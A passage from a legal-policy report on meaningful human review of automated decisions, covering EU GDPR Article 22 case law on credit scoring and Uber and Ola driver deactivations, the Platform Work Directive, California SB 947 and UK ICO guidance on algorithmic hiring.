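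The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court held that it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that the score affects borrowers because banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low.

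The Court's main argument was that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because both companies could escape the article by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA would know how it had reached the score but would owe OQ no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would owe an explanation but generally could not give one, because it did not know how the score had been reached.

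The ruling makes the exceptions hard for credit agencies to use. An agency normally has no loan contract with the borrower, so it can't easily rely on the contract exception and needs either explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring. The Court had serious doubts about the German provision on which SCHUFA's scoring relied, and left the Wiesbaden court to examine it. The Court also held that any authorising law must provide for human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision.

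The Court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. The refusal rate after a low score is easy to measure, but it is as ambiguous as the override rate, because officers might have refused the same people without seeing the score. Suppose two banks each have officers decide 100 low-scoring files with the score visible, then give the same officers 100 comparable files with the score hidden.

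| | Refusals with the score shown | Refusals with the score hidden | Effect of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Bank B | 95 | 40 | 55 |

Both banks refuse low scorers in almost all cases. At Bank B the score determines the outcome in more than half of those cases, while Bank A's officers would nearly always have refused based on the rest of the file. A court that looked only at the refusal rate would treat the two banks alike. This comparison takes some effort, but a bank that says its officers decide for themselves ought to be able to produce something like it.

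The reasoning extends beyond credit. Austria's public employment service built a system that grouped jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work, and counsellors were to decide what support each person got. Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside a ruling in the service's favour. Counsellors had the last word, but that did not settle the matter, and the lower court had to establish how far their decisions actually depended on the grouping.

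### The explanation an applicant can demand

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. The car buyer can point to the phone bill only if somebody tells her that it counted against her. The GDPR's data access rules entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but companies and regulators disagreed for years about what this meant.

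Case C-203/22, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, arose after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

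The Court thought an explanation could suffice if it told people how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could write to the car buyer that an unpaid bill of €240 lowered her score by 45 points and that she would have passed without it. Those two facts are enough for her to object and reveal very little about the model. This kind of explanation is less useful when a score combines hundreds of small influences and no single change would have been decisive.

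Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that the company must submit the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in that case. National law cannot exclude access in advance for every case involving a trade secret.

The GDPR guarantees information about the logic involved "at least" for automated decisions covered by Article 22, so a bank that can show an officer made the decision has a stronger argument for disclosing less.

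### What makes a person's involvement count

Article 22 does not define "solely", so the authorities have had to work out how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article. The Working Party's final guidelines of February 2018 state that a controller cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to count, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set a similar standard for reviews under paragraph 3, where the reviewer must also consider anything the applicant adds.

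The bank's officer could meet most of these criteria on paper. The job description grants authority, a training certificate shows competence, and the officer has access to the full file. The guidelines give much less detail on whether the officer has time to open it. The Dutch data protection authority addressed working conditions more directly in a practical tool it released for consultation in March 2025. Its questions cover the reviewer, the design of the technology, the work process and how the organisation governs the review. A competent officer can still have no real influence, for instance because of time pressure or a screen that hides relevant information.

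The most detailed criteria come from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, builds on its report of September 2025 about common misconceptions of human oversight. The checklist is for institutions to assess themselves, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal test of compliance. Still, many of its items are things an inspector could check:

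- The reviewer's task description states explicitly that the reviewer may override the system, and reviewers can stop the whole system without fear of reprisal.
- Each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while reviewing.
- The organisation logs and analyses every override, and audits a fixed share of all decisions, for example 10%, including favourable ones.
- Reviewers sometimes decide cases without the system's help, so that the organisation can see whether they still can.
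- At least two people independently examine decisions with legal effects or a high impact, such as disciplinary proceedings, and the organisation records how often they disagree.

A workload limit would have revealed the furniture shop's shortage of reviewers before any manager started to skim. The unaided decisions would also give a bank much of the data it needs to calculate how strongly it draws on a score.

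Other items are more doubtful. The checklist recommends showing a confidence score next to each output, which is the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. The score may help an officer find the uncertain cases, but an officer who sees 97% may just as easily decide not to look at the phone bill. The EDPS is less cautious than AESIA about planted errors, and recommends using them to keep reviewers alert wherever this harms neither the reviewers' work nor the people concerned.

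The EDPS also considers a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful results to be deficient in design, and says that the institution should not put it into service until it has dealt with the risks. On that view, if a loan officer overturns forty refusals in a week, the lender has a reason to switch the scoring system off and should not take the overrides as proof of good oversight.

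### Does the article reward pretending?

Critics have long complained that the word "solely" in Article 22 invites evasion. A company that adds a person to an automated process can claim that the article doesn't apply. If the claim succeeds, the company no longer has to rely on one of the article's exceptions or offer human review on request, but the applicant benefits only if that person reviews the decision.

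The claim shouldn't succeed, because authorities and courts look at the person's actual influence on the decision. The Working Party's guidelines require this, and a Dutch appeal court did so in cases brought by Uber and Ola drivers. As controller, the bank must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so it can't simply assert that its officers exercise judgment. It must also carry out an impact assessment if it bases such decisions on systematic and extensive automated evaluation, even where a human takes part, and the Working Party expects the assessment to describe the degree of human involvement.

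This is a good answer in cases that reach an authority, but getting a case there is difficult. An applicant whose refusal carries an officer's name has little reason to suspect that the officer approved it in two seconds, and she may not receive the information that would reveal this. Authorities can inspect lenders on their own initiative, but they can't inspect all of them.

The temptation to fake human review depends on how much work the alternatives take. Suppose a bank refuses 20,000 applications a year. Reviewing each one properly for 15 minutes would take 5,000 hours, while clicking "confirm" after two seconds would take about 11 hours. If the bank instead automated its refusals openly under one of Article 22's exceptions and 3% of the applicants asked for a human review, 600 reviews of half an hour would take 300 hours.

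Pretending that a human reviews decisions saves only 289 hours compared with open automation, which is hardly worth the risk of a fine, but it saves nearly 5,000 compared with real review. The temptation to pretend is therefore strongest where no exception permits open automation. The contract exception is narrower than many lenders would like, because the Working Party reads "necessary" strictly. A controller must show that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, although the guidelines accept that a very large number of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. A bank that already employs loan officers may find it hard to argue that human involvement is impractical.

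Open automation can also leave applicants worse off. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 refusals are wrong. If officers review every file and catch 60% of the errors, 600 wrongly refused people get their loan. With review on request, if half of the 600 people who ask have a good case and reviewers correct 80% of those refusals, 240 people do. If officers confirm each refusal with a two-second click, nobody does. A law that makes open automation easier to justify would probably help applicants whose bank now only pretends to review refusals and harm those whose bank reviews them properly.

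### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission presented a package of changes to EU digital law on 19 November 2025, after a four-week call for evidence. One change would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The new text would no longer state a right not to be subject to an automated decision. It would say instead that such a decision may be based solely on automated processing only in the three cases already allowed. The contract exception would also apply whether or not the decision could be taken by non-automated means.

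Objections concentrated on the change from a right to a permission. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, wrote that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. Read literally, "may, only where" forbids everything outside the three cases, just as the current text does. The wording could still matter in a dispute, because judges tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and have less reason to read a list of permitted cases that way. People also find it easier to rely on something the law calls their right.

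The clause about contracts would have changed more in practice. At present, a bank that claims automation is necessary has to answer the objection that an officer could decide instead. Under the Commission's text, that objection would fail. A recital in the preamble adds that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive one, so the bank would have to compare automated systems only with each other, not with a person.

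The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, quickly deleted the new Article 22 in its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion. A draft in April introduced a different amendment. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), states that this draft preserves the existing prohibition, the wording as a right and the three exceptions. The point about contracts remained only in recital 38, under which automated processing can be necessary even if it is not the only way to take the decision.

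Moving the point from the article to a recital weakens it, because recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. The Court of Justice has also read "necessary" for a contract strictly elsewhere in the GDPR. In a 2023 case about Meta's use of personal data, it required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract. A bank that relied on recital 38 would have a better argument than it has today but could still lose, and a court could still consider whether a human could have made the decision. Lenders who wanted a clear right to automate have therefore gained little from this version.

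The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, kept the same explanation in recital 38. It also kept the rights to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision, in a renumbered paragraph. Governments did not agree on the whole package until the autumn, and the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their position on 21 October. A summary by SCL, a British association for technology law, covers GDPR amendments ranging from the definition of scientific research to the deadline for reporting data breaches, but lists none to Article 22. This is consistent with a compromise that leaves the article's substance alone.

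The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, by the count of GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the privacy organisation noyb's assessment that most of the centre-right European People's Party leans towards looser digital rules, the centre-left wants to keep the current ones and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. Parliament, the Council and the Commission will then negotiate the final text, and the Commission's version of Article 22 could in principle return. The United Kingdom has already replaced the article in its own law with more permissive rules.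 EU lenders must follow the current wording until a new law applies, so a bank that wants to automate loan refusals still has to explain why a loan officer could not make them.

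## Uber and Ola drivers: court rulings on deactivation, and newer laws on dismissal

Less than three years after Article 22 began to apply, judges in Amsterdam had to decide how much a fraud reviewer must do before a decision counts as human. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers, which cut them off from work through the app. It told each driver that it had found fraud and that the decision was final, but gave three of them no details of the alleged fraud. The drivers sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, with support from a British union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU).

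### Two reviewers in Kraków

Uber described a two-stage procedure in which software checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules and flagged possible fraud, and members of its operational risk team in Kraków then investigated. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, internal protocols required these employees to look at facts beyond the software's output before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. Two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to *March 2021*, a note on the first ruling by the labour research foundation WageIndicator. As described, this was stricter than the furniture shop's gate, where one manager could approve most refunds.

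In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account that people had made the decisions, so Article 22 did not apply. Van Helden (2021) noted in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* that the judges had few precedents.

Drivers for Ola, a ride-hailing company with a similar app, did better in court the same month. Ola's system deducted money from drivers' pay for trips it classed as invalid, without any employee taking part. The court held that these deductions were solely automated decisions and ordered Ola to explain the logic behind them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), two Dutch legal scholars, describe this as the first time a court in the Netherlands recognised a right to such an explanation. Together, the two rulings suggested that a company's legal exposure depended on whether it could describe a review procedure.

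A few weeks before the Uber ruling, the court had annulled Uber's dismissal of six drivers in a separate case, treating the dismissals as solely automated decisions. That judgment made the news in April 2021 and seemed to contradict the later ruling. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that Uber had one week to restore the accounts. But Uber had not appeared in court, so nobody had argued its side. In ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), Uber complained that the judgment was "automatic and not considered", and the drivers' lawyer replied that bailiffs had delivered the papers to Uber's headquarters. Because it was a default judgment, it shows very little about what Article 22 requires.

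### Why the appeal court disagreed

The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of three of them. It held that Uber had profiled them by using data from the software to assess their reliability and behaviour, and that closing their accounts had both legal and significant effects. The remaining question was whether the involvement of the two employees in Kraków meant that the decisions were not fully automated.

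The court concluded that the employees' part had been little more than "a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*. This was because Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, given examples, or made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had. The court also saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to tell their side.

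The two courts considered much the same procedure. The district court accepted the description of it as sufficient, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done in these particular cases. The appeal court's approach fits the GDPR better, because the controller has to be able to demonstrate that it complies. It also means that a company that kept no record of its reviewers' work can lose even if they worked conscientiously. Uber could at least have shown that its reviewers were able to reject flags by telling the court how many they had dismissed in a typical month, and why.

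The requirement that two people agree did not help Uber, though it might have caught a careless colleague, because it gave the court no reason to think that either employee had considered anything beyond the software's output.

The remaining driver lost. Uber stated, and nobody disputed, that its staff had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found it plausible that a person had intervened. Uber's message to him had also described what he was accused of. It is sensible for a court to look for an interview, because it leaves a trace and brings in information that the software does not have. But the loan officer who telephones every applicant and then confirms every refusal would also pass this test, so an interview is only indirect evidence. The interviewer may have no power to change the outcome, or may have decided beforehand.

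### An explanation that Uber did not give

The court ordered Uber to tell the three successful drivers which factors had counted in the decisions and roughly how much weight each had carried, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. Uber had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters evade its checks. In this case and two related ones, the court ruled that the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information, and that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary.

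The related cases concerned Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers and setting fares, and Ola's scoring of how likely a driver was to commit fraud. The drivers largely won those too. But *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on all three judgments, criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A worker needs an explanation just as much when a person signs a decision that an algorithm has mostly made. Metikoš prefers the position of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered disclosure although the decision was not fully automated. The driver who had been interviewed, for example, lost his claim to an explanation because the court found that a human had intervened.

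In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order in the case of two of the three drivers. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had supplied more information about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing useful about the automated part. The penalty was €4,000 a day with no upper limit, and had reached €584,000. The union was a party to the dispute, but Eurofound (2023), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, also records the finding that Uber had not complied.

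The Dutch data protection authority took longer than the courts and imposed a far larger penalty. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all when Uber suspended drivers suspected of fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

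Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems suspended drivers who appeared to have taken needless detours to inflate fares, or to have accepted trips that they did not intend to complete. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Uber says that these suspensions were usually short, that it has never automated permanent removals, and that it plans to appeal. Records should be able to settle whether permanent removals were automated. Uber's argument about short suspensions is weaker, because a driver who is locked out for three days loses three days' income even if an employee later lifts the suspension. The CNIL makes the same point about drivers who cannot earn while their accounts are blocked.

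Drivers are now extending the argument to decisions that no employee could realistically review. In a collective claim published in 2026 by de Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each trip and chooses which driver is offered the trip. If the claim succeeds, Uber could hardly comply by hiring people to check every fare before a passenger gets into the car, so it would have to fit one of the article's exceptions or change how it sets pay.

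### The Platform Work Directive: a human must decide

The drivers who sued in Amsterdam had to prove that a decision was "solely" automated before they had any rights under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, drops that condition for the most harmful decisions. Its Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract with a platform, or any decision that does them equivalent harm. The automatic suspensions for which Uber was fined would breach this rule even if they lasted only an hour.

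The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and a platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. These requirements are close to what the appeal court found missing in Uber's case.

Article 11 covers decisions that an automated system took or merely supported, so workers keep their rights under it even when a human signs off. The platform must name a contact person who can discuss the decision, and must give written reasons no later than the day an account suspension or closure takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is no longer possible.

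These protections cover self-employed people as well as employees. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Dutch Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound (2026), so a rule limited to employees would have left many of them out.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so until a country has done this, a driver generally can't enforce it against a private company. Progress was uneven. *From gig to guarantee*, by the international law firm CMS, reported before the deadline that Hungary had taken no steps. *A window of opportunity at risk* warns that the German government could miss the chance to go beyond the directive's minimum standards in its national law. Where the national law is late, drivers can still rely on Article 22, which applies directly, but they must again argue over whether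 a decision was "solely" automated.

### California's SB 947: a human must corroborate

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy, a website that tracks legislation, reproduces the enacted text in *SB 947* (2026). Under the law, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that purpose.

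Under this last rule, a manager who dislikes the reviewer's conclusion cannot dismiss the worker based on the score, but could still do so on other evidence. The enforcement section also helps workers, because once somebody has shown that a system was used, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it complied with the law. The Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber because the company had not provided that kind of proof.

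The statute's corroboration requirement is weak. The reviewer may rely on either the data "collected or used to produce" the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, evaluations and witness interviews, so the system's own data is enough. The statute doesn't define "primarily" or "corroborate", and sets no standard for the reviewer's training or independence.

Earlier drafts gave workers more protection. The June version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The May version also covered independent contractors, according to another analysis for the Legislature (2026). The successive drafts collected in *SB 947* (2026), from the Californian news organisation CalMatters, show that the legislature replaced "worker" with "employee" and deleted "deactivation"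 from the main provisions. The word remains once in the enforcement section, apparently by oversight. Workers also lost the right to sue for damages themselves and the right to a copy of twelve months of their data. They may now request only a description of that data.

| | Platform Work Directive | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Anyone working through a platform, employed or not | Employees |
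| Decisions covered | Restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract | Discipline and dismissal |
| The human's task | Take the decision | Corroborate the output, if the employer relied primarily on it |
| Evidence required | Not specified | The system's own data is enough |
| What the worker learns | Written reasons by the day it takes effect | Notice with the decision, and a description of their data on request |
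| Second look | On request, answered within two weeks | None |

### One driver under both laws

Suppose a driver carries passengers from an airport into the city at night. Over three weeks, the company's software flags fourteen of her trips as detours to raise the fare because she drove several kilometres further than the expected route. She drove further because the city had closed a bridge for night repairs, and the software's map did not include the closure.

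The reviewer opens the system's data and finds fourteen location traces, the expected routes and the fares. The data is accurate, but it looks like fraud. The evidence that would clear the driver is in the city's roadworks notices or her own memory. Studying the traces for an hour instead of a minute will probably make the reviewer more confident in the wrong conclusion that she committed fraud.

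Suppose the driver is an employee of a Californian taxi company, so SB 947 protects her. If the reviewer signed without opening anything, the company would struggle to prove that it had complied, because the reviewer would not have corroborated the flag. Comparing the traces with the expected routes and agreeing with the software would satisfy the text of the law. A court might read "corroborate" more strictly, since the ordinary meaning suggests support from another source. But the legislature removed a requirement for an independent investigation from a draft of the bill, which makes the strict reading hard to defend. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, a September 2026 analysis by CDF Labor Law, which advises employers, also treats the system's data as acceptable corroboration.

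The driver then receives a notice that the company relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the result. She can ask for a description of her data, see the fourteen trips and realise what happened. The notice gives her a person to contact, but that person has no obligation to reopen the case.

Under the directive, only an employee could decide to lock her account, even temporarily. The directive does not list what that employee must examine, so one who looked only at the traces might comply with the letter of Article 10. If the employee just clicked "confirm", a court would probably reason as the Amsterdam appeal court did and hold that no human had taken the decision. Either way, the driver would get written reasons by the day the suspension began. She could then request a review and explain about the bridge, and the platform would have two weeks to answer. The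 employee's first decision might well be wrong, but the review would probably correct it.

How many wrongly flagged drivers a reviewer can clear depends on the evidence the reviewer sees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software wrongly flags 100 drivers in a year. In 25 cases it has misread its own data, for instance by counting one trip twice. In the other 75 the data are right, but they leave out the innocent explanation, such as a closed bridge. A perfect reviewer who sees only the system's data can clear 25 drivers. If the reviewer also speaks to every driver and confirms the explanation in two thirds of the other cases, that clears another 50. Interviews would help less at a company whose software makes mostly clerical errors. Dishonest drivers will offer such explanations too, so someone has to check them, which takes time.

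### What employers and critics object to

Employers complain mainly about the time this takes. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected the February 2026 draft of SB 947 to cause significant operational and compliance problems for companies that use automated tools. The California Hospital Association opposes the bill through a coalition and singles out the written notice and the independent investigation in its *Bill Tracker*. In Europe, the employment law firm Littler expects the directive's rules on automated systems to be challenging for platforms.

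The objection has some force for suspensions. A platform that must wait for an employee may leave a real fraudster on the road overnight, and passengers would suffer from the delay. The directive addresses this through staffing, which a company the size of Uber can afford more easily than a small delivery app. A platform could also take a milder step than suspension while it waits, such as holding back the disputed part of a fare, although a large enough deduction might itself count as equivalent harm.

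In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a predecessor bill in 2025. Fisher Phillips (2026), another employers' law firm, reports that he found its requirement to warn workers in advance overly burdensome. The 2026 bill required notice only afterwards. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had argued that workplace software was causing accidental dismissals, according to HR Dive, a trade news site. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from McNerney's office, calls the bill the first of its kind in the country. It is an advance for employees whom software would otherwise have dismissed without human review, but it does not help most people in the Uber drivers' position, because California generally treats app-based drivers as independent contractors.

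Critics on the workers' side worry more about enforcement than wording. James Farrar, the ADCU's general secretary, said in 2023 that the proposed directive would be "a pointless paper tiger" unless governments enforced it. Uber's conduct after the appeal ruling gives his concern some support, since the company had not provided an explanation after 146 days despite a daily penalty of €4,000.

SB 947's civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends half an hour on the system's records, corroboration costs $30. Skipping it would save money only if the chance of a penalty were below 6% (30 ÷ 500). Some employers may realistically gamble on that, because the dismissed worker cannot sue under the act and must persuade the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to take the case. Either of them can also ask a court for punitive damages and legal fees, which would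 increase the employer's loss. A four-hour investigation with an interview would cost $240, but the act does not require one, so employers can skip it without risking the penalty.

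## Hiring: recruiters who review algorithmic scores

California's SB 947 protects people who already have a job, but employers also use software to score applicants, usually before a candidate has spoken to anyone. A graduate scheme may receive 10,000 applications for 100 places. Recruiters can't read that many carefully, so a tool scores the applications and the recruiters look at the scores. The legal question is then whether a person or the tool rejected the other 9,900.

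### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". EU courts and regulators had to work out a similar test from the word "solely" in Article 22.

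The bigger change is to the rules for decisions that count as solely automated. The EU prohibits such decisions when they have significant effects, with three exceptions, while the UK now allows them unless a restriction applies. The main restriction, in Article 22B, concerns sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. If a hiring tool uses such data even in part, the employer needs either the candidate's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that makes the decision necessary. In all other cases, Article 22C requires the employer to tell candidates about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Article 22D allows the government to adjust these rules by regulation, for example by declaring that a certain kind of human involvement does or does not count.

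A British employer can reject candidates automatically if it is open about doing so and provides the safeguards, so it has much less reason than a bank in the EU to pretend that people review its refusals. This helps candidates only if the employer realises that its decisions are automated.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains what counts as human involvement in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, and should have the influence and authority to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and has to take into account the data behind the decision. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person. If a recruiter checks only one rejection in twenty,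 the other nineteen candidates have had no human involvement, so spot checks do not take the process outside the ADM rules. Designing the system or entering the data does not either, because the person doing that work never considers the individual case.

The ICO's test for meaningful human involvement can be modest. In one example that passes, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the attendance data and issues a warning. As with the airport driver's location traces, the data may be accurate and still omit an innocent explanation, such as a hospital appointment approved by the employee's supervisor.

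The ICO also excludes some automatic results because it does not consider them "decisions". A system has to evaluate or analyse personal information to make a decision, so one that merely applies a fixed rule written by a human does not count. Many employers begin recruitment with yes-or-no "kill questions" about matters such as the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. The ICO's *Key findings*, part of its report on recruitment, treats the resulting rejections as outside the rules. That seems reasonable for the right to work, but less so for a required skill. An applicant who ticks "no" because the question is ambiguous is rejected just like one with a low score, but has no right to ask a person to look again.

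The guidance on these points was still a draft in June 2026. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, says a revised assessment will accompany the final text. The consultation could therefore still change the criteria, but the definition in Article 22A will stay the same.

### What employers thought they were doing

In March 2026 the ICO reported on an inquiry into how more than 30 employers automate recruitment. It questioned the employers about their processes, read their privacy notices and risk assessments, and discussed the problem with outside organisations at a roundtable. The ICO describes the findings as a snapshot and names no employers or tools. The inquiry did not study outcomes, such as how many suitable people the tools turned away.

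The employers mostly used the tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduates with little work history. Some tools scored CVs and written answers. Others scored behavioural games or predicted personality from what candidates said in video interviews and how they said it. The ICO found no employer using AI to detect emotions from biometric data.

According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers believed their tools only supported human decisions. They pointed out that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select the candidates who went forward. But the evidence indicated that the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. They could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications, and the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely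 to look at low scorers.

The ICO found that employers who wrongly believed they were not automating decisions had not put the required safeguards in place or properly told candidates about the automation. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which would be a reasonable start, but many had not fully assessed whether their processes were fair or produced discriminatory results.

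It also casts doubt on official figures for how common automated decisions are. The ICO's draft assessment cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10% of large ones. The assessment infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But businesses classified themselves in that survey, and the employers in the inquiry got that classification wrong. By contrast, the ICO reports that in a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% automated rejections entirely.

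### Green, amber and red

The ICO gives the example of a tool that rates each candidate green, amber or red and also shows the manager the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but in practice studies the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections and that these are solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

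Suppose a hotel group has 60 interview places and 1,000 applicants. The tool rates 200 applicants green, 300 amber and 500 red. The manager spends six minutes on each green file and on each of 100 amber files, which takes 30 hours. The manager spends three seconds on each red file, or 25 minutes in total, and invites 50 green and 10 amber applicants to interview.

| Rating | Applicants | Files read | Invited | Rejected after reading | Rejected unread |
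|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 200 | 200 | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| Amber | 300 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 200 |
| Red | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The manager has made a real decision about the 300 applicants whose files were read. By the ICO's reasoning, the other 700 were rejected automatically, including the 200 rated amber whose files nobody opened. The tool may have scored one applicant rated red on incomplete answers because the upload cut them off halfway, an error that anyone who opened her file would have noticed.

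The overall override rate would not reveal this. If green counts as advice to interview and red as advice to reject, the manager overruled the tool 150 times in 700, or about 21%, which looks like independent judgement. But the rate is 75% for greens and zero for reds. The manager reviews the greens carefully and spends only three seconds on each red, although the reds are the candidates who most need someone to find a mistake.

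The ICO lets employers choose between two ways to comply. The hotel group's manager could read the remaining 700 files, which would take another 70 hours at six minutes each. Or the group could accept that it automates these rejections, tell candidates so, and have a person review a rejection when the candidate asks. If 5% ask and each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 17.5 hours. Under this second option, the woman with the truncated answers gets an interview only if she suspects that something went wrong and asks for a review. The group should therefore give her reason to suspect it in the notice, for instance by saying that her answers scored low because they were very short.

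Spot checks are still useful, even though they don't count as meaningful involvement in the decisions they skip. The group could take 100 red files at random and ask a manager to read them without seeing the colours. If the manager would have interviewed 8, the tool is probably turning away about 40 promising people among the 500. With a sample this small, the true number could be anywhere from about 13 to 67, but the group would still know far more than it does now.

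### Professionals who often ignored the advice

A recruiter who reads every file would satisfy the ICO, but the colour on the screen could still influence them. In a European Commission experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals chose applicants alone, with a fair system or with a discriminatory one. The advice had only a limited influence, which the design of the task helps to explain.

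The researchers first had 528 people from the general population of Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and got 61 sums right on average. The researchers then trained models to predict each applicant's performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory version, which they called generic, also used gender and nationality. The hiring model was about 85% accurate without those two variables and 91% accurate with them.

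The professionals first stated which characteristics they valued and which type of applicant they preferred. Each then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Those who had advice saw a plus or minus grade for every characteristic and an overall grade, so they could see when an applicant lost marks for being a woman. The researchers also warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. HR staff earned money for every correct sum by one of the people they had chosen.

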